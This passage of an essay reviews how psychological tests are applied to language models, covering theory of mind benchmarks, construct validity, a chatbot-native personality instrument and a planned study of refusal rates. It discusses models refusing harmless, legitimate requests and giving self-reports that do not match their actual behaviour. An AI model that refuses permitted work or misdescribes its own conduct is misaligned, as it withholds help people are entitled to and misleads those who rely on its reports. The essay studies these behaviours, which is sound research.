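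But "didn't know" was the correct answer to every item, so a model that always gave it would also get a perfect score. Always giving that answer could explain Llama 2's success on the original test and GPT-4's on the reworded one. Tests for people can guard against this. The version in *Mentalization deficit in bipolar patients during an acute depressive and manic episode*, for example, mixes five faux pas stories with five control stories.

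Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In the faux pas version, the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know. In another version it implied that they did, and in the neutral version it gave no indication either way. The researchers tested 900 people on one item each and collected 270 responses per model. People and both GPT models shifted towards "didn't know" in the faux pas version and towards "knew" in the version that implied knowledge. Llama 2 gave more "didn't know" answers to the faux pas version than to the neutral one, but its answers to the other two versions didn't differ significantly from each other.

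That last result is weak evidence of a default on its own. The Bayes factor was 0.56, which means that the data were only about 1.8 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The answers to the first question, whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have, are more convincing:

| Respondent | "Yes" in the faux pas version | "Yes" in the neutral version | "Yes" when the speaker knew |
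|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 2 answered that every story contained an offensive remark, including the stories without a faux pas. Its high score on the original test therefore came mostly from a bias toward this answer, which happened to match the scoring key.

GPT-4 showed the same reluctance in the new stories. It was unsure in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral version, while 28 of 303 people were unsure. When the story implied that the speaker knew, GPT-4 was unsure in 17 of 90 responses, and none of the 298 people were. Strachan and colleagues suggest that training GPT-4 not to make up facts caused this caution, but they didn't test this. The original answers may not have been mistakes, because the curtain story never states what Lisa knew. "It is unclear" is a defensible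 answer to a literal question, even though most people would answer "no".

### Matching answers, matching computations and acting on them

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement about whether language models have theory of mind comes from two different definitions. One requires only that a model's answers match people's, while the other also requires that the model reach those answers by the same kind of computation. Most claims that models have theory of mind use the first definition, and most claims that they lack it are based on attempts to test the second.

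A correct answer on a theory of mind test can be compared to a pass on the mirror test, in which an animal sees a red dot on its forehead in a mirror and tries to touch it. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test might still be valid for children. Ullman uses this reasoning to reply to Kosinski's dilemma that either the models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it.

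Hu and colleagues prefer the second definition, but it is hard to apply because psychologists disagree about what computation people perform. People may use a theory of how beliefs cause actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states fairly directly from visible features. Hu and colleagues also warn that harder stories introduce other demands, such as physical reasoning or keeping track of more characters. Details in a written story can also mislead. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may assume the detail matters and conclude that Sam must rely on the label. Hu and colleagues recommend control conditions for these demands, human comparison data, and models that developers don't keep updating on the test items.

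In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied the internal workings of two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. They found a group of attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) that track when a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared for false photographs, where a photo shows an object in its old place after the object has been moved, and in a task without natural language. Photographs don't have beliefs, so these models solve false-belief stories at least partly with a mechanism more general than theory of mind. The researchers leave open whether the models also use computations specific to beliefs.

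*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) criticises most tests for measuring only whether a model can predict another agent's behaviour. The paper calls this ability literal theory of mind and contrasts it with functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that behaviour. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a model shows literal theory of mind by predicting rock and functional theory of mind by playing paper. Riemer and colleagues found that many open models predicted well but struggled to adapt, even to very simple partners.

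A model's result on a functional test matters a great deal if the model is supposed to work with people. It is weaker evidence about whether the model understands them, because a model playing rock-paper-scissors could correctly predict that its opponent will play rock and then fail to choose paper. Functional tests need a control for this, such as telling the model what the opponent will play and checking whether it chooses the winning move.

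Most scores in this literature come from old models. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 matched adults overall on nested questions, such as what one person thinks another believes, and beat them at six levels of nesting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, describes a newer benchmark on which GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance. None of these results covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so they can't show what the best current models get wrong.

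### A network of predictions

A larger set of false-belief stories wouldn't settle what the score means. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers and finds that most of the work has focused on this one kind of test. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should first write down how an ability relates to specific tasks and to other abilities, and only then build the benchmark. This is Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, and Freiesleben compares it with two rival accounts of validity:

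| Account | When a theory of mind test is valid | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (Denny Borsboom) | The ability exists in the model, and differences in it cause differences in scores | It is unclear what having the ability would mean inside a language model |
| Inferential (Samuel Messick, Michael Kane) | Evidence supports the conclusions and uses that people base on the scores | It offers little help in defining the ability |
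| Nomological (Cronbach and Meehl) | Scores relate to other measures as the theory of the ability predicts | Correlations alone don't establish a cause |

Freiesleben's main example is reasoning, which correlates with working memory in people. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory. Either the benchmarks are poor or the correlations found in people don't hold for models, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. Borsboom would object that even a perfect pattern of correlations isn't enough to show that a test is valid. Freiesleben replies that the pattern would at least justify using the human word for the model's ability, and that a real cause of the scores should produce such correlations anyway.

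The accounts can also be combined. Sahin and colleagues' results are the kind of causal evidence Borsboom asks for, and they are directly relevant to one of the network's predictions, that theory of mind is distinct from general skill at tracking outdated information.

Researchers have tested several such predictions, with mixed results:

| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Answers change when the character's belief becomes true | GPT-4 mostly passed Kosinski's controls; davinci-003 mostly failed |
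| Scores on the two types of false-belief task agree | Correlation of 0.98 across Kosinski's 11 models |
| Models good at one theory of mind test are good at others | Mostly true of Strachan and colleagues' three models, except on faux pas, where a default answer distorted the ranking |
| Models that predict others well also adapt to them | Often false for the open models that Riemer and colleagues tested |
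| Beliefs involve something that photographs don't | Partly shared mechanism in two models; any belief-specific part is unknown |

Kosinski takes the correlation of 0.98 as a sign of high reliability and a single underlying factor, perhaps the ability to detect false beliefs. But seven of the 11 models solved no tasks, and GPT-4 was far ahead of the rest. Almost any two tests that only GPT-4 did well on would correlate strongly in this group, even if one tested arithmetic and the other French.

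A better study would check whether theory of mind tests still agree after allowing for general ability. Suppose that false-belief and irony scores correlate 0.80 across models, and that each correlates 0.85 with an exam that has nothing to do with minds. The partial correlation, which removes what the exam can explain, is

(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.28

Most of the apparent agreement would then come from some models being better at everything. A study would need about 100 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting the remaining correlation of 0.28. Zierahn and colleagues' panel of 244 models might be large enough, although many of those models are closely related.

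## Tests designed for language models

When a human questionnaire fails on language models, researchers can adapt it or write a new test. They disagree about which is better, and the first large test built from chatbot behaviour has only partly settled the question.

### Replacing human tests or adapting them

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, revised in May 2026, argues for designing new tests for language models instead of reusing human ones. Most of its authors also ran the 2023 factor analyses of Llama 2 and the GPT models. The paper compares a chatbot's personality score to the reading from a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

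Test developers calibrate a questionnaire's items and scoring on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, that doesn't include language models. The trait a test measures in people may not apply to models either. Psychologists developed the Big Five by studying differences among people, who have bodies and social lives. Even if chatbots' item statistics matched those of people, chatbots might differ from each other in ways the Big Five doesn't describe.

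The best argument from Sühr and co-authors is that many studies of model personality could hardly have produced evidence against the idea that models have personalities. They draw on Paul Meehl's demand that a theory should face "grave danger" of being refuted. For example, a study might find that a model's Big Five scores are close to the human average. In one human reference sample, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a 5-point scale. A model that gives the same answer to every item scores 3 on a balanced scale, which is within that range. If the model had scored far from the human average, the researchers could have said that it had an unusual personality.

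Zhicheng Lin's *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025, published in a journal in 2026) takes the more moderate position that a missing factor structure may mean the questions suit models badly. Lin recommends redesigning the test before abandoning the construct. For example, conscientiousness in a person involves effortful self-discipline, but a model's version might consist of well-organised answers and careful attention to instructions.

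Lin has three rules for adapting items:

- Keep the construct's role in the theory, but remove anything about bodies, feelings or life history.
- Prefer concrete scenarios with observable choices to abstract self-descriptions.
- Don't reuse published items word for word, because the model may have seen them in training.

The advantage of this approach is that an adapted construct keeps its links to other constructs and to behaviour, which gives researchers predictions to test. Lin cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, who adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly people associate two ideas. Models' hidden sentiment towards neutral words correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text they later generated. Word associations and generated text are quite closely related, so this is an easier test than predicting conduct from a personality scale, but it shows that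 a method designed for humans can still work when adapted for models.

Lin argues that researchers should normally name the measured behaviour, such as "response-organisation tendency", and use the human word alone only after demonstrating that the measurements are equivalent. For example, Lin would replace "LLM selfhood" with "self-referential response consistency".

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Sühr and co-authors accept that some traits of models may overlap with human ones, and Lin expects that tests will rarely justify the human name. They disagree mainly about where to start, which probably depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents needs the original human questionnaire, because the aim is to reproduce human answers to it. A researcher comparing chatbots would do better to start from behaviour on which chatbots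 visibly differ. Zierahn and colleagues' adapted Big Five items met their standard for content, but four of the five traits still merged.

A test written for AI still needs validation. Sühr and co-authors give the example of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with 303 items on chemistry and 1,763 on law. Extra training on law would raise a model's overall score, but it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence had risen. They accept that benchmarks can still be useful for ranking models. Researchers who rebuilt well-known image-recognition tests found that accuracy changed but the ranking of models mostly stayed the same. But these rankings are reliable only among models trained on the same data.

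### Building a test from chatbot behaviour

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by Juan Manuel Contreras, tests whether human constructs explain why models' self-reports match their behavior poorly. Contreras kept the usual 5-point agreement scale but wrote new items about things chatbots do.

Contreras started with a list of behaviours that earlier research had found to vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing too readily with users. Contreras sorted these into 12 provisional groups and wrote 20 statements and five multiple-choice scenarios for each, 300 items in total. About half of the statements were reverse-keyed. One forward-keyed item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

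Contreras also worded the statements to describe tendencies ("I tend to") instead of feelings, and avoided "always" and "never", which produce uniform answers. The statements also avoid self-criticism, because models uniformly deny doing anything "unnecessarily". A model can more easily agree that it declines requests "that others might consider acceptable".

In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times at a temperature of 1, each time in a new conversation. They also took the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Of the 258,097 responses, 99.96% were usable.

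Contreras used the first 15 runs of the 240 statements to find factors and the other 15 to check them. A standard statistical rule suggested 19 factors, many of them small and apparently related to method. Contreras therefore compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose the five-factor solution because it replicated best and was the easiest to interpret. Contreras then kept the 100 statements that loaded at least 0.40 on one factor and below 0.30 on the others.

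| Factor | What a high score claims | Items | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, gives structured answers, engages | 29 | 0.972 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgment | 26 | 0.974 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests, is cautious | 16 | 0.936 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 10 | 0.930 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help | 19 | 0.940 |

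The factors were nearly the same in both halves, with a similarity (Tucker's φ) of at least 0.957. They also looked distinct from the Big Five. The largest correlation between a new factor and a Big Five trait was 0.53, and none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The high alphas call for some caution. Few negatively loading items remain in the boldness and verbosity scales, so a tendency to agree could inflate their consistency, as in other scales with low response orthogonality. In the same study, for example, alpha for the Big Five Inventory's extraversion scale was 0.932 with only the forward-keyed items and 0.167 with all items.

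### How much 25 models can establish

Replication across the two halves is weaker evidence than it looks because both halves contain the same 25 models. The models' factor scores correlated at 0.965 or higher between halves, so items that grouped together by chance in these models would probably do so in both halves.

The 240 statements form 28,680 pairs. With 25 independent models, about 1,400 of those pairs would correlate beyond ±0.40 by chance if all the items were unrelated. Leaving out each developer's models in turn is a better check, and each time at least 90 of the 100 items stayed on their original factor. Even so, Contreras doesn't claim that the five factors are independent of the models chosen.

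The overall fit was poor too. In the more flexible of two confirmatory analyses, which let items load on several factors, the CFI was 0.646 and the RMSEA 0.072. The stricter analysis had a CFI of 0.528. Contreras points out that the CFI tends to fall when each factor has many items, but a version with six items per factor reached only 0.813, well below the usual cutoff of 0.95. The five factors are a reasonable summary of how these models describe themselves, but a different panel could easily produce different ones.

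### Comparing self-reports with replies

Contreras then wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in total. A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings covering 300 of these replies. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged all the replies except those from its own developer's models.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
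|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports were nearly unrelated to the human ratings (average 0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Claude Opus 4.6's self-reports placed it 1.98 standard deviations below the average model in guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports placed it slightly below average, while people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above.

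Guardedness is the most informative failure, because people rated it more reliably than any other factor. However, only four of the 20 requests were written to bring out caution. On those four, the correlation was 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62, so a longer set of risky-sounding requests might show some relationship.

Verbosity was the partial exception. Its correlation was 0.40, or 0.71 after correcting for noise in both measures, but the interval for the uncorrected figure runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. If these self-reports reflect a model's behavior at all, they seem to reflect unrequested additions more than length.

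On responsiveness, self-reports agreed better with the model judges than with people, even after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The correlation of 0.53 with the model judges would look like good support to anyone who validated the questionnaire with AI judges alone.

Contreras checked whether a single shared quality could explain all three sets of scores. Suppose self-reports, human ratings and judges' ratings reflect that quality with strengths a, h and j, each between 0 and 1. Their correlations are then ah, aj and hj. Multiplying the two that involve the judges gives ahj², which can't exceed ah, so the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. It was 0.18, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a single quality. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 had a p-value of 0.042, which would not be significant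 after correction for testing five factors. This difference is a reason to include human raters, but it doesn't establish that models share a bias about helpfulness.

An earlier version of the analysis also failed to reverse-score items that loaded negatively, and the resulting guardedness score correlated −0.42 with the correct one. Fixing this error removed an apparent positive relationship between self-reported and observed guardedness. The alphas did not reveal the error because they had been calculated correctly.

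The study suggests that human vocabulary doesn't fully explain the gap between self-report and behaviour, though rating scales could still be part of the problem. The scenario items covered the same 12 groups of behaviour as the statements, yet the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

### Scenarios in place of self-descriptions

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRAIT, a test with 8,000 scenarios covering the Big Five and three dark traits. Popa and colleagues later used TRAIT's dark-trait scenarios in their experiments on faking.

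The researchers started from 71 items in two human questionnaires. GPT-4 expanded them into 1,600 more specific descriptions, such as preferring sociable hobbies to solitary ones. For each description, they drew 20 everyday situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge, and GPT-4 picked the five most relevant and turned them into questions. In one question, the user takes walks to clear their head but finds them less peaceful after inviting friends. The model chooses among four pieces of advice, two typical of an extravert and two of an introvert. Two psychology professionals checked 200 items and identified the intended level of the trait 97.5% of the time.

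This format deals well with refusals. When eight models answered freely, they refused 53.9% of the Big Five Inventory's items but only 3.1% of TRAIT's Big Five items. It is less successful against changes in presentation:

| What changed | Answers that changed, Big Five Inventory | Answers that changed, TRAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 62.0% | 33.5% |
| Instruction | 37.2% | 31.6% |
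| Wording of the item | 22.9% | 24.5% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may be lower now. Part of the improvement may come from the format, since an answer on a 5-point scale can change in more ways than a choice among four options. Randomising the order of the options, as Popa and colleagues did, deals with label preferences but not with social desirability, because the model can often identify which reaction sounds better.

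The answers also depended heavily on the situation. For extraversion, answers to the five scenarios based on the same description split three to two 53.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for five coin tosses. A model's average over 1,000 scenarios could still be stable, but its score on a short version of the test would depend a great deal on which situations were included.

### Judgements of words and open answers

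Meyer and colleagues point to two methods that are less like questionnaires. Both infer a disposition from many responses to controlled material and account for likely artefacts in the analysis.

Kriegmair and Wulff, in their study of word ratings, split each rating into five parts:

rating = overall average + consensus about the word + the model's general bias + the model's deviation on that word + noise

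The consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average, about twice the share of the word-specific deviations, which exclude general response bias and noise. When the researchers simulated data without real deviations, their estimated share never exceeded 0.033%.

The equation has no term for a tendency to use the ends of the scale. Suppose the average rating for pleasantness is 5, and the models agree on 2 for "funeral" and 8 for "holiday". A model that exaggerates all differences from the average by 20% will answer 1.4 and 8.6. Its deviations of −0.6 and +0.6 cancel out, so the analysis attributes them to the individual words rather than to general bias. Exaggeration probably explains only a little of the result. If it varied between models with a standard deviation of 20%, it would contribute 0.2² × 32.1, or about 1.3 percentage points, to an average share of 16.9%.

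A more serious gap is that the researchers adapted each scale's instructions from the original human study and did not separate the effect of this prompt wording from the model's peculiarities. It is also unknown whether those peculiarities predict behaviour.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, used open-ended answers to measure political bias. They took 89 statements from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with little documentation. GPT-4 reworded each statement and wrote a version from the opposite political side. The three versions, each combined with ten ways of asking for a response, made 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered each prompt three times, giving 88,110 responses.

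For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, the researchers subtracted the share of disagreeing answers from the share of agreeing ones. The overall score is

political bias = (right-wing score − left-wing score) / 2

The overall bias is negative for a left-leaning model. If a model agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 10%, its left-wing score is 0.7. If it agrees with 70% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its right-wing score is 0.5. Its overall bias is then (0.5 − 0.7)/2, or −0.1. A model that agrees with everything gets the same score on both sides, so acquiescence cancels out and the overall bias is zero.

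The instruction-tuned models mostly leaned left, but their scores often changed with the prompt, which testing with a single prompt would not have shown. The Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5.

Open answers keep a model's preference for certain option labels from affecting the results, but researchers have to interpret each answer. Faulborn and colleagues trained a classifier to label answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. It performed well on answers it labelled with at least 90% confidence, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 0.93. They discarded the rest, about a third of the data. If vague or balanced answers are harder to classify, discarding them will make models look more opinionated than they are.

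Some of the opposite statements don't exactly reverse the originals either. One original statement favours a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections. Its counterpart is that it is crucial to have a democratic leader who works cohesively with parliament. A respondent could easily reject the first more firmly than they accept the second.

### A plan for testing one claim

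Lin's workflow has six stages: define the goal, validate the instrument, design the study, run it, analyse the results and report them. Lin's earlier framework, *From Prompts to Constructs*, uses the example of a model that endorses "I am anxious" to show that the evidence researchers need depends on whether they want to classify the text, describe the model, simulate people or explain how minds work.

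A researcher who claims that model A is more cautious than model B first has to define "more cautious". It could mean that A fully answers fewer requests that sound risky but are legitimate, such as a parent's question about how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child. This definition describes behaviour, so the claim doesn't require evidence that A worries about anything. The claim fails at this stage if expert reviewers can't agree which requests are legitimate, because refusing a dangerous request isn't overcautious.

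The researcher then builds and validates the test. It consists of 200 requests about medicine, law, computer security and other subjects, each in two wordings. Each model answers several times in new conversations. Human raters score each reply as a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal, without knowing which model wrote it. Contreras's results are a good reason to use these ratings instead of asking the models how cautious they are. The claim is doubtful if the raters disagree too often, or if A is rated more cautious with one wording and B with the other. If A refuses more medical requests and B refuses more security requests, the researcher should report two tendencies instead of one.

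Lin also warns that comparisons between models may need evidence of measurement invariance. Two models are too few to test this, so the researcher would need to give the requests to a larger panel of models. Some requests may be harder for A to answer than for other models with similar refusal rates, perhaps because A doesn't understand a technical term. If the difference between the two original models disappears when those requests are removed, it isn't evidence of caution.

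The researcher needs evidence from other behaviour to justify the broader word "cautious". For example, they could check whether A asks for confirmation more often before deleting a user's files. If it doesn't, the claim about refusals may still hold, but "cautious" is too general a word for it.

When designing the test, the researcher varies the actual risk, for example by adding details to the same question that make a harmless purpose clear or a harmful one likely. The test also includes harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. If model A refuses these as often as the risky ones, it is reacting to vocabulary. The researcher chooses the main comparison and the number of requests before testing. If the difference in refusal rates between the models has a standard deviation of 0.5 across requests, an 80% chance of detecting a difference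 of 10 percentage points requires (2.8 × 0.5/0.10)², or 196 requests.

The researcher records the exact model versions, dates, settings and raw replies during the study, and repeats some requests at the end to check whether the answers have changed. If a model's answers changed because its developer updated it, the results combine data from two different models. If a separate safety filter produced the refusals, they are evidence about the product, not the model inside it.

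The analysis compares A and B on the same requests, so differences in how risky the requests sound don't affect the comparison. Suppose A refuses 30% of 200 requests and B refuses 18%. If the per-request differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in refusal rates runs from 5 to 19 percentage points. The claim would be unsupported if the interval included zero, or if the result reversed when the researcher changed the system prompt or counted partial answers as refusals. Running each request ten times would give 2,000 replies per model, but still only 200 independent requests.

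The researcher should report the versions tested, the kind of request used, and that model A refused more often under those conditions. The claim can extend to similar requests, but not to the developers' other models, because only two models were compared. A second team could still refute it by writing new requests of the same kind and finding no difference. Lin also warns that a test validated on one version of a model may not work on the next, so the researcher would have to repeat the checks when either developer released a new version.
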